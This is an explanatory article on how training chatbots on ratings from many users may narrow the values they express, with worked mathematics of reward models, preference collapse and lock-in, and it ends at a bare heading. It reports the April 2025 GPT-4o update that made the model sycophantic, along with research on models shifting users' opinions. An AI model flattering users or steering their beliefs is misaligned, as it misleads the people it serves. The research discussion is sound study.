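# How one AI model shared by millions can narrow user feedback and the values models learn

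## How people's ratings shape a model that millions share

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text how to continue any text it receives. The company that makes the model then trains it further so that its continuations consistently read as helpful answers. Part of this training uses people's opinions of the model's answers, such as which of two replies they preferred or whether they clicked a thumbs-up. The resulting model can reach a very large number of people; ChatGPT alone has over 800 million weekly users, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

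Some researchers worry about the feedback that comes from so many people using so few models. Users rate the answers those models happen to give. The people who leave ratings may not represent all users, and earlier versions of the model may already have influenced their opinions. If the next model learns from these ratings, the range of values that chatbots express could shrink from one version to the next without anyone choosing this. How likely this is depends a good deal on how companies collect and use ratings.

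### From raw text to a chatbot with manners

Training starts with pre-training, in which the company feeds the model text from the internet and other collections and adjusts the model's internal numbers when it predicts the next piece of text badly. The resulting base model can continue a sermon or a forum argument about equally well, and it has no consistent style of its own.

In the next stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these examples as the work of "humans or existing models", so an older model's habits can enter a newer one before anyone has rated any answers.

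The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt and writes several answers, one or more reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This pushes the model towards whatever scores best rather than towards reproducing the mix of opinion behind the scores.

People cannot score every answer a model writes during training, so companies collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model to estimate the rest. In each judgement, called a preference comparison, a person reads a prompt and a few candidate answers, rarely more than four, and picks the best. Thousands of these comparisons make up the preference data, and anyone who contributes to it is a rater, whether paid by the company or an ordinary user. The company trains the second model, called the reward model, on this data, using a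 statistical formula that turns choices into scores. The reward model can then score any answer without human help, including answers to prompts that no rater saw.

Ordinary users supply judgements in several ways. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, but gives no information about what else the model could have written. In a side-by-side choice, the user picks the better of two answers, as paid raters do. In an A/B test, the company gives a new version of the model to a small group of users and looks at their clicks, their choices and how much they use it. The test need not change the model, but it helps the company decide which version everyone else gets. Clicks can also be used directly in the reward, as they were in a GPT-4o update in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew that update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter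 its users.

### Written specifications and AI raters

By 2026 much of the training signal comes from sources other than people's ratings. Companies write long documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and train the models to follow them. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call *Claude's Constitution* the "final authority" on what Anthropic wants the model to be. Claude also does some of the rating. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later versions on both. A model that rates responses in this way is an AI rater.

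Human ratings still count. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom list Anthropic as their affiliation, describe the newer methods but say human feedback "continues to play a central role". In its summary of Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, Anthropic (2026) lists user data from feedback among the training material. When OpenAI sets rewards, it considers whether users like an answer, along with whether the answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec. Neither company gives proportions in these accounts, so an outsider cannot tell from them how much of a chatbot's manner comes from user feedback and how much from the document.

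This shift could either reduce narrowing or make it worse. A written text doesn't change when users' opinions do, and its writers can address narrowing directly. Askell and colleagues, for example, point out that Claude talks with a great many people at once, and want it to avoid encouraging "a homogenization of views". But a small group writes the text, and *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) starts from the concern that a constitution by particular authors may give the model their cultural outlook. An AI rater that grades answers from its own model family may also well give high ratings to the kind of answer that family already produces.

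### Where the word "monoculture" comes from

Farmers who plant a single crop, a monoculture, risk losing all of it to a single disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, applied this idea to employers who all screen applicants with one algorithm. They proved that two firms can make worse hires overall when they share an algorithm than when each relies on its own judgement, even if the algorithm is more accurate. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the term "monoculture" to systems that only share components, and asked whether such systems all fail the same people.

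The second firm's choice explains the seemingly paradoxical hiring result. Both firms rank the candidates, and one of them, picked at random, hires first. If they share the algorithm's ranking, the second firm hires the next candidate on the same list, which contains the same errors. With its own ranking, it would assess the remaining candidates independently, and under fairly mild conditions that is worth more than the algorithm's extra accuracy. The loss can occur without any outside shock.

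How far this generalises is uncertain. In tests by Bommasani and colleagues, sharing training data reliably made models fail the same people more often than chance would predict. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results depending on how it was adapted. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there does not look serious. It leaves several other models of monoculture as an open question.

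A chatbot's successor learns from the people who used the chatbot, whereas an employer's algorithm in the hiring models does not learn from the applicants it ranks. Monoculture here means that many people or institutions depend on the same system, or on systems that behave alike. This section is about what happens when that system also helps produce its own training data.

### The argument in five links

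*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses the example prompt "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people who write this would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others want a secular one about time and healing. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of every 100 people who send this message would prefer the religious reply, and that the model writes one in 5 of every 100 tries.

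**Link 1. Raters see only answers the model tends to give.** Companies usually produce candidate answers by temperature sampling, which draws several answers from the model independently and at random. With two draws, a rater sees one religious and one secular reply less than 10 times in 100. With four draws, at least one religious reply turns up about 19 times in 100. Otherwise, a religious rater picks the best of several secular replies, and the choice is recorded the same way as one the rater was satisfied with. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. They stress that the model can write the religious reply, and a user who asks for a prayer will presumably get one. The problem is that people rate what the model writes by default, which is usually secular.

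**Link 2 is that the raters are few, or unlike the people who use the model.** Suppose the company hires its raters mainly from secular cities, so that 20 in 100 of them prefer the religious reply instead of 40. Then the few comparisons that offer a real choice also understate the demand for that reply. Using volunteers does not remove this problem, since the people who click on thumbs are self-selected. Nor do specifications, because only a small group writes them. Links 1 and 2 are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. Even a perfectly representative panel cannot choose an answer that nobody shows it, and offering varied answers does little good if only one sort of person rates them.

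**The third link is that aggregation drops minority preferences.** Aggregation means combining many people's judgements into one score or one model. An ordinary reward model gives each answer the same score for everybody. If most raters chose the secular reply, it scores higher, and reinforcement learning then makes it more common still. The religious reply may fall from 5 tries in 100 to 1, although 20 in 100 raters wanted it. Even if better recruitment had raised that share to 40 in 100, the secular reply would still have scored higher. But a reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it can learn that someone who mentions a mosque or a priest would welcome a religious reply. The minority therefore loses mainly when the prompt gives no hint of who is writing.

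Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a video site's recommender system optimises for each viewer separately, while today's language models mostly optimise for all users together. Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to change this by training or designing models to serve people whose values differ. Qiu and colleagues doubt that personalisation alone would help, since they think it would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

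**In link 4, users drift towards the model.** After a year of secular consolation, some people who once wanted the religious reply may no longer miss it. Their beliefs may have changed, or their faith may be intact but they have come to think a good chatbot answer is a secular one. Both changes affect what they click, but only the first is a change in their values. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments in which models influenced people's opinions through writing help, search and conversation, but add that influence is not in itself necessarily harmful or irreversible.

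**Link 5: retraining repeats the cycle.** The company trains its next model on the new clicks, treating the current model's influence on users as fresh evidence of what they want, which creates a feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues attribute the error to double counting by both sides. Developers treat preference data as independent of the model that helped shape it, and users treat the model as an outside authority although it has been learning from them. The extreme outcome is lock-in, in which one set of beliefs or values dominates and later evidence or dissent no longer shifts it. Other forces work against the loop, including people who check facts for themselves and model abilities that do not come from human opinion.

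The first three links are enough to give one model narrower values than its public has, even without a loop. Link 5 can also do some damage without link 4. Once the model gives the religious reply only 1 time in 100, a pair of its replies includes both kinds only about 2 times in 100, so the next round of raters has even less chance to object, however firmly they hold their views. Link 4 adds the more troubling possibility that after a while few of them would want to object. If link 4 doesn't hold, people still disagree, and a company can find that disagreement by asking them about answers its model does not normally give.

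### Similar answers, similar judgements and similar values

People who discuss this subject often run together three findings that can come apart.

Models can give similar answers while their users disagree sharply about which answers are good. Answers can also differ a great deal in wording and still express the same values. For example, ten condolence messages could be written in ten different styles and all be secular. Zhang and colleagues found that making a model's word choice more random did not reliably make the values in its answers more varied.

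Raters can choose the same response even when they want different things. If all the candidate responses are secular, a believer and an atheist may well both pick the kinder or clearer one, and their agreement reveals little about what either would have asked for. Agreement in preference data is therefore weak evidence that people agree, unless the responses differed in a way that mattered to them.

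Similar values in the trained model are harder to establish than either of the others. Values concern how the model weighs considerations against each other across many situations, including ones where nobody has collected ratings. Two models might give the same default reply to a grieving stranger but different replies once the stranger mentions a funeral mass. To show that values have narrowed, a researcher has to vary the situation and see which considerations the answers favour. Showing that ratings caused the narrowing requires changing the ratings and training again.

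Each link therefore needs its own kind of evidence.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrow candidate answers | Measurements of what different models answer to the same prompts; training runs that vary the candidates | Whether people wanted the missing answers, which takes a survey |
| 2. Few or unrepresentative raters | Records of who did the rating, set against surveys of the wider public | How much the final model would change with other raters |
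| 3. Lost minority preferences | Mathematical results on ways of combining preferences; training runs that compare them | How closely a company's real mix of rewards resembles the rule under study |
| 4. Drift towards the model | Experiments that assign some people to use a model and others not | Whether a shift after one session lasts, or grows with years of use |
| 5. Repeated retraining | Mathematical models and simulations of many rounds; chatbot logs from before and after new releases | Whether the assumptions hold in practice, and whether the release caused the change |

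## Mathematical models of combining many people's preferences into one

In the running example, 60 of every 100 people who write "I'm struggling with a loss" would like a secular reply and 40 a religious one. A company has to turn that disagreement into scores and use them to train one chatbot. When there are only two kinds of reply, the scores preserve the 60/40 split. How much of the split reaches the chatbot depends on how the model behaved before this training and on a number the company chooses.

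### From votes to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score, r, and links the gap between two scores to the chance that one answer beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's score rises further above the other. Inverting the formula converts votes into scores. If 60% of raters prefer the secular reply, the gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

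That gap is equally consistent with a public in which 60 people firmly want the secular reply and 40 firmly want the religious one, and with a public of 100 waverers who would each pick the secular reply six times in ten. The scores are identical in both cases, although the situations are very different for anyone deciding how a chatbot should talk to the bereaved.

### From scores to a chatbot

With nothing to hold it back, reinforcement learning would push the model towards the top-scoring answer every time. A 51% majority would be enough, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on a reward model learned from people's choices.) The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for straying from the reference model, which is the model as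 it stood before this stage. Training then maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets how much that distance costs. The best possible result has a short formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

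new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

For two answers, training multiplies the old odds by exp(gap/β), which in the example is 1.5 to the power 1/β. If the model starts out giving each reply half the time, β = 1 makes the odds 1.5 to 1, which matches the raters' 60/40 split. With the same rater preferences but β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the split is roughly 98/2.

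In the running example, though, the model initially wrote the religious reply 5 times in 100 rather than half the time. The table shows results for a few illustrative cases.

| Religious replies before training | Raters who prefer the religious reply | After training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 31% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 40% | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.09% |
| 5% | 60% | 7.3% | 11% | 75% |

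A strong penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model. If 60% of raters want the religious reply but the reference model gives it only 5% of the time, training with β = 1 raises that to just 7%. With a weak penalty, the model can move further from the reference model, but it then gives the majority's preferred reply more often than the majority's share of raters. If 40% of raters support a reply that starts at 5% and loses most of its comparisons, no value of β will bring it up to 40%, because training can only lower it.

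Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme outcome, in which the model practically disregards the minority's preference. They trace it mainly to a lopsided reference model, since an answer with zero probability keeps zero probability whatever the raters prefer. In an appendix, they examine the effect of a small β separately and find that at β = 0.1 a 70% preference becomes more than 99%. Preference collapse therefore has two possible causes, which need different fixes.

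To check whether reference models are lopsided, they drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. The reference model very often assigned nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length explains part of this. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or pieces of words, so a long answer is far less probable than a short one, regardless of content. Two texts can also differ enormously in probability even if religious and secular replies are about equally common overall, so the experiment supports the formula better than it supports any claim about viewpoints.

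Later work attributes the loss of variety to the training objective itself. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a model which loses its variety has often optimized its objective correctly, because linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.001, they note, effectively one answer remains. They also show that when two answers earn the same reward, changing β does not make the rarer one more likely relative to the other. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which concerns training on problems with checkable solutions, contains a general version of the result for unequal rewards. The best-scoring strategy's probability can be brought as close to 100% as desired once the reward gap divided by β passes a finite threshold. In the 60/40 example, the secular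 reply's probability exceeds 99% once β drops below about 0.09.

Whether so small a β is realistic depends on the scale of the rewards. If a company halves both β and every reward, it trains exactly the same model. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilising reinforcement learning for language models, reports that standard practice uses values of 0.1 or less, but a value that suits rewards for correct solutions can't simply be carried over to Bradley-Terry scores.

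### Whether a chatbot should match the split at all

When a model cannot tell who is asking, collapsing to the majority's reply pleases more people on a single question than representing both groups fairly. Suppose 60 people in 100 want a secular reply and the other 40 do not. Always giving the secular reply satisfies 60 of them. Giving it at random 60% of the time satisfies only 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 on average, while giving it 98% of the time satisfies about 59.6.

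On questions of fact, few people would want a model's answers to match the spread of public opinion. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the public believes, which a model should be able to describe but shouldn't state as true in half its answers.

The argument against collapse is that the same people keep losing. Under the 98/2 model, the same 40 people lose nearly every time on this question, and perhaps on many others where their outlook is in the minority. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes this point with an example in which 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like caveats. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. The chatbot could also ask the bereaved person whether faith matters to them, an option the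 two-answer formula leaves out, and then hardly anyone would have to lose.

### Differences between raters that nobody records

Real preference data covers many kinds of answer, and here the scoring step itself causes harm. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse this in *Distributional Preference Learning*, using "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's religion, income or mood. They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers in the set. The model ranks answers this way because it has only one score per answer to adjust, and the best fit makes each answer's predicted total of wins match its actual total.

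Each comparison counts the same, however much the choice matters to the person making it. One example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from poorer ones. If 80% of students each lost half a point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% each gained ten points, showing it would raise the average benefit by 1.6 points. But answers that included it would lose 80% of their comparisons, so training would teach the chatbot to leave it out.

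Siththaranjan and colleagues don't reject Borda outright. They note that its ranking agrees with the ranking by average benefit if unrecorded differences add the same sort of random noise to every answer. They also warn that giving extra weight to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

The Borda count also makes an answer's score depend on which other answers it is compared with, and this property matters more for a chatbot with narrow habits. In a hypothetical example, raters compare three replies to the bereaved person, and each pair is compared equally often. One reply is secular, one is religious, and one is religious but clumsy. Everybody prefers the good religious reply to the clumsy one, and 60% prefer the secular reply to either. The secular reply therefore wins 60% of its comparisons. The good religious reply wins 40% against the secular one and 100% against the clumsy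 one, which averages 70%, so it gets the top score even though most raters prefer the secular reply.

If the clumsy reply is secular instead, the good secular reply wins 80% of its comparisons and the religious reply wins 40%. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes gives a gap of about 1.24 between the two good replies, three times the 0.41 gap from their head-to-head votes alone. When a model writes mostly secular replies, most of the replies that the good ones are compared with will also be secular. A narrow set of candidate answers can therefore inflate the majority's lead even when the comparisons include an alternative.

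Borda-style scoring can therefore hurt either the majority or the minority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learning and voting, lists both "majority dissatisfaction" and "minority erasure" among the expected failures of such scoring. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues about reward models that must compute scores as a weighted sum of an answer's features. Such a model can rank answer A below answer B even when every rater prefers A. The proof uses two nearly identical answers constructed for the purpose, so it shows that this failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

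### How much a small group loses

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) ask in *MaxMin-RLHF* how badly one shared reward must fit a particular group. Their bound on the mismatch, measured as the distance between the parameters of the shared reward and those of the reward that the group would have chosen for itself, is

mismatch ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the preference data, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D limits the size of the numbers that describe an answer. With two groups, ε is the difference between their preferences. If the data splits 80/20, the factor 1 − η is 0.8 for the minority and 0.2 for the majority, so the minority's guaranteed mismatch is four times as large. A further theorem extends this to the trained model, giving a lower bound on how much the group loses compared with having its own model. This bound rises as the group gets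 smaller, as its preferences get more unusual, and as β shrinks.

The paper calls this an impossibility result, which is true but sounds more dramatic than it is. Any compromise between people who want different things leaves some of them worse off than they would be with a model made for them alone, including the compromise the paper recommends, which maximises the reward of the worst-off group. The result is more informative about how the loss depends on group size. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward that is linear in an answer's features, and it doesn't cover groups whose preferences aren't distinctive in the required sense.

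Their experiments indicate the size of the effect. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with opposed tastes and trained one reward model on the combined feedback. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model correctly predicted 70% of the first group's choices and 67% of the second's. When the second group outnumbered the first ten to one, accuracy fell to 42% for the first group, worse than a coin toss, and rose only to 72% for the second.

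In another test, 80% of the simulated raters wanted cheerful film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. GPT-2, a small language model, wrote cheerful but long-winded reviews when trained on the pooled votes. The team's alternative method produced reviews that were both cheerful and short. The two preferences were compatible, and pooling the votes had lost the answer that suited everybody.

### Pooled training as a randomly chosen rater

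In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues describe a model by its "impact", a list of numbers showing which way its choices lean compared with a coin toss. Each person's welfare is then a weighted sum of those numbers, which makes it much easier to compare ways of combining preferences. They proved that training on pooled, anonymous votes has the same average impact as a simple lottery that, for every question, picks a rater at random and gives the answer that rater would choose. This result seems at first to contradict the claims about collapse.

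In the running example, the lottery gives the secular reply 60 times in 100 and the religious one 40 times, so the minority keeps its full share. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the fitted Bradley-Terry probabilities as the chatbot's own behaviour, which amounts to setting β = 1 and starting with a model equally likely to give either reply. The two results are compatible because the scores still reflect the raters' disagreement. That disagreement disappears from the chatbot's replies when training pushes hard on the scores, or when the model rarely wrote the minority's answer to begin with. A company that wanted to keep the 40% would have to change the training or the starting model, and hiring more raters wouldn't help.

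People can keep their share and still be poorly served. The lottery can do arbitrarily badly on average when a few people care intensely and many others lean slightly the other way, which is the Pell Grant problem again. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in four datasets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and didn't find it. But they inferred how strongly people felt from how consistently they chose, and someone may consistently prefer bullet points without caring much.

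In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 people, pooled training left some of them worse off than a model that picked at random. So did a model that maximised total welfare. Requiring that nobody's welfare fall below a chosen floor fixed this by giving extra weight to people close to that floor. Average welfare dropped as a result, and higher floors reduced it further. Whether the protection justifies that loss is a moral question, but the method at least shows how large the loss is.

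### What a million users add

If a company has only a small panel of raters, clicks from a million users can help with some of the problems above, but not all. The next two calculations are illustrations, with numbers chosen to be easy to follow.

The first concerns comparisons that never take place. Suppose the model gives a certain kind of answer with probability p. The probability that exactly one of two independent replies is of that kind, allowing a comparison with something else, is 2p(1 − p).

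| How often the model writes this kind of answer | Useful contrasts in a million comparisons |
|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 95,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 19,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 200 |
| 1 in a million | about 2 |

If the model gives the rarer answer 1 time in 100, a million users provide 19,800 comparisons between the two answers, enough for the company to estimate the share who prefer the rarer one to within about 0.7 of a percentage point. If the model gives it 1 time in a million, the company gets about two comparisons, too few to estimate that share. Adding users makes estimates more precise for the differences people see, but provides no information about differences they don't see.

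Even the rows with many useful contrasts assume that all million comparisons are about the same kind of question. If the comparisons were spread evenly over 10,000 topics, an answer that appears 1 time in 100 would get about two contrasts per topic, although a reward model can apply some of what it learns from one topic to another. Choosing the pairs deliberately takes far fewer comparisons. A thousand pairs that each put a religious reply next to a secular one contain as many useful contrasts as about 50,000 random pairs in which one of the two kinds appears 1 time in 100. Experiments are needed to find out how rare particular kinds of answer are in candidate sets, and whether raters favour familiar-sounding text.

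The second calculation is about influence. A million ratings are worth a million independent opinions only if the raters made up their minds separately. If any two ratings have a correlation of ρ because something has influenced all the raters, then n of them carry as much information about an average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ratings. For a million ratings and a correlation of only 0.01, this comes to about 100. Adding more users barely helps, since the result can never exceed 1/ρ. An analyst who overlooked the correlation would report that 60% of people prefer the secular reply, give or take 0.1 of a point. The proper margin is nearly 10 points.

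This is a problem of monoculture because so many people share the same influence. If 1,000 unrelated chatbots each served 1,000 of the same million users, the million ratings would be worth about 91,000 independent ones, assuming a correlation of 0.01 among users of the same chatbot and none between users of different ones. Each chatbot would sway its own users as much as before, but the separate influences would largely cancel out. Most of that advantage would disappear if the 1,000 chatbots all behaved alike.

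The formula concerns what people would think without the shared influence. If the company only wants to know what its users like today, a million ratings measure that very precisely. The formula also treats the influence as a random disturbance that could have gone either way. A chatbot that steadily pushes everyone towards secular replies adds a bias as well, which a larger sample can't correct. The 0.01 is an assumption, and real correlations presumably vary from topic to topic.

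Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even with unlimited, independent ratings, no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from comparisons alone, because the comparisons may not contain the necessary information. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured the loss as the best average benefit that any permitted model could achieve, divided by what the trained model achieves in the worst case. With ordinary reward-model training, this ratio can grow exponentially as people's choices follow their preferences more closely. Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head votes, has the smallest possible worst-case ratio. Typical losses may be much milder than these worst cases.

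More raters can make a ranking harder to find. Majorities sometimes prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which forms a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, if people's preferences can take any form, the chance of such a cycle approaches certainty as the number of raters grows. A reward model will still put the three answers in order, because it gives each one a single score.

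### Where the formulas and real chatbots part ways

All of these results describe training that reaches its mathematical optimum. In practice, companies may stop training early, which leaves the model closer to its starting point. The Borda theorem also assumes that raters compare every pair of answers equally often, but real raters see only a small share of the pairs, and the reward model has to estimate the rest. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that this makes it harder to tell which voting rule the training actually applies.

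The mixture of rewards matters just as much. Suppose human preferences make up a fifth of the total reward, and the other rewards, such as those for correctness and safety, score the secular and religious replies equally. The gap between the two replies then shrinks from 0.41 to 0.08. With β = 0.1, a chatbot that started out equally likely to give either reply would give the secular one 69% of the time instead of 98%. Giving human feedback less weight protects the minority if the other rewards are neutral, but an AI rater that slightly favored secular replies would undo that protection.

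Finally, the formulas treat people's preferences as fixed and cover a single round of training, although each round starts from the shares the previous one produced. It is also hard to work backward from a chatbot's replies to the preferences it learned from, because many histories can produce the same shares. A chatbot that gives the secular reply 98 times in 100 may have learned from a public split 60/40 under a weak penalty, or from one split 98/2 under a strong penalty, or it may have rarely given the religious reply even before training on feedback.

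## Mathematical models of repeated training on users' feedback

A single round of training can leave a chatbot giving the secular reply far more often than its raters wanted. The next round may start from that chatbot, with raters who have spent months talking to it. Some mathematical models of repeated training track how people's beliefs change as they listen to the AI, while others hold people's preferences fixed and track only the AI's answers. Both kinds can end with almost no variety left, although fairly small changes to their assumptions can prevent this.

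### An AI that learns from the people it advises

The lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues has N agents, one AI and N − 1 users, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. For illustration, let it be the percentage of bereaved people who find religious words comforting. At each step:

1. Every agent takes a noisy measurement of its own, perhaps by noticing how a grieving friend reacts, and averages it with its earlier measurements.
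2. The AI reads the estimate that each user held a step earlier, along with that user's confidence, and combines these reports with its own measurements.
3. Each user reads the AI's estimate from a step earlier and combines it with their own measurements in the same way.

Confidence here means precision, which is one divided by an estimate's variance. Precisions from independent pieces of evidence add up, and the agents add them as if the reports were independent. But each report already contains some of what the listener said earlier, so both sides double count their old evidence.

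The trust matrix records how much of another agent's stated confidence each agent accepts. With three users it looks like this:

| Who listens | To the AI | To user 1 | To user 2 | To user 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 0 | λ1 | λ1 | λ1 |
| User 1 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 3 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trust of 1 means counting a report's stated confidence in full, and a trust of 0.1 means counting a tenth of it. The zeros between users mean that they don't talk to each other.

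Suppose each of N − 1 users starts with one unit of confidence. The AI collects λ1 from each user, for a total of (N − 1)λ1, and each user then adopts a fraction λ2 of that total. One round trip therefore multiplies confidence by (N − 1)λ1λ2. Confidence from recirculated old evidence fades if this product is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1, while each agent's real evidence grows by only one measurement per step. Qiu and colleagues proved that beliefs settle on the true value when the product is at most 1, and that the chance of settling exactly on it is zero when the product is above 1.

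With N = 101, the product is 100λ1λ2, so lock-in follows whenever both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. If both are 0.2, the product is 4, and one unit of confidence comes back as 4, then 16, then 64. If both are 0.05, it comes back as a quarter, then a sixteenth. The first round is somewhat useful because the AI passes on what 99 other people have noticed. The trouble comes from later rounds, when the same observations return as if they were new.

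### How much the threshold depends on trust

The theorem shows that a locked-in belief is wrong but doesn't give the size of the error, which can be calculated from the same equations. Above the threshold, each measurement gets less weight than the one before. With 100 users and trust of 0.105 in both directions, just above the threshold, the final belief draws on about 40 steps of everyone's measurements, and its typical error is only about 2% of a single measurement's. With trust of 0.5, the belief rests mainly on the first two steps, and the error rises to roughly 10 to 20%.

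These figures assume that users' mistakes are independent and average out. If the early users all shared a bias, the group would keep it. The group would also miss any later change in the truth, because new measurements would have almost no weight. For questions of value, which may have no true number, this inability to change is the more worrying part of the result.

If trust stays at 0.1 each way, the product is about 10,000 for a million users. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a poll of five million may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. Whether lock-in occurs depends on how fast trust falls. If the AI averages its users' reports instead of adding up their confidence, then λ1 is 1/(N − 1), the number of users cancels out, and the product is just λ2. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI more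 than their own evidence.

In this model, discounting the AI by a fixed percentage does not protect a user, because confidence that grows exponentially eventually outweighs any fixed discount. The theorem extends to trust that varies between users and changes slowly over time, provided the sum of all the λ1λ2 products stays above 1. A few trusting users can supply most of that sum. The conclusion depends on agents adding up confidence without limit and without checking where it came from. A real sceptic would presumably stop being impressed at some point, and a cap on how much confidence anyone accepts would end the growth. Subtracting one's own earlier contribution would also end it, and a company could at least attempt this.

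Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, leave out the growing confidence. In their model, each person starts with one piece of private information, then repeatedly averages the beliefs of those they listen to with the output of an AI. That output mixes the AI's previous output with a weighted average of everyone's current beliefs. Everyone eventually agrees, and the model shows whose information that agreement reflects, compared with a plain average of everyone's original information. It can't show that AI reduces variety, because people would end up agreeing even without the AI.

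The AI can make this better or worse. If it updates too quickly, no range of training weights improves the outcome across a broad set of plausible social networks and patterns of AI use. If it updates slowly enough, some weights do. An AI that updates quickly is repeatedly trained on beliefs it has already shaped, while one that updates slowly retains more of what people believed beforehand. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that several local systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, improve learning in every environment they considered. Replacing these systems with a single global one worsens learning on at least one topic.

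### A hundred simulated debaters

Before studying logs of real ChatGPT use, Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop with language models instead of equations. OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-Nano played both a hundred users and an authority they consulted. The four topics came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis.

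In each round, the authority read beliefs from the group and stated one of its own, and every agent then updated its belief according to an assigned level of trust. GPT-4.1, a larger model, scored each belief from 0 to 1, with 0 and 1 representing opposite extremes. On all four topics, the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, the agents began in two camps with an overall average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were around 0.9. The result held across eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

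The instructions probably explain some of this. The agents were told that the authority had expertise, were forbidden to call the issue complex and had to take an "unambiguous stance". The authority was asked to choose one of the existing beliefs. When a finite group keeps copying its own opinions, some disappear by chance, as surnames do in a small village, even if nobody becomes more confident.

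The agents also received no new evidence, so the simulation could not test whether evidence would have changed their views once they agreed. Lock-in differs from ordinary agreement because it resists such evidence, and Qiu and colleagues list this resistance among the things they want to study next. The simulation does show that language models given these roles can turn a divided group into one with a single view, and that this view can be extreme.

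### Ten rounds of choosing the best answer

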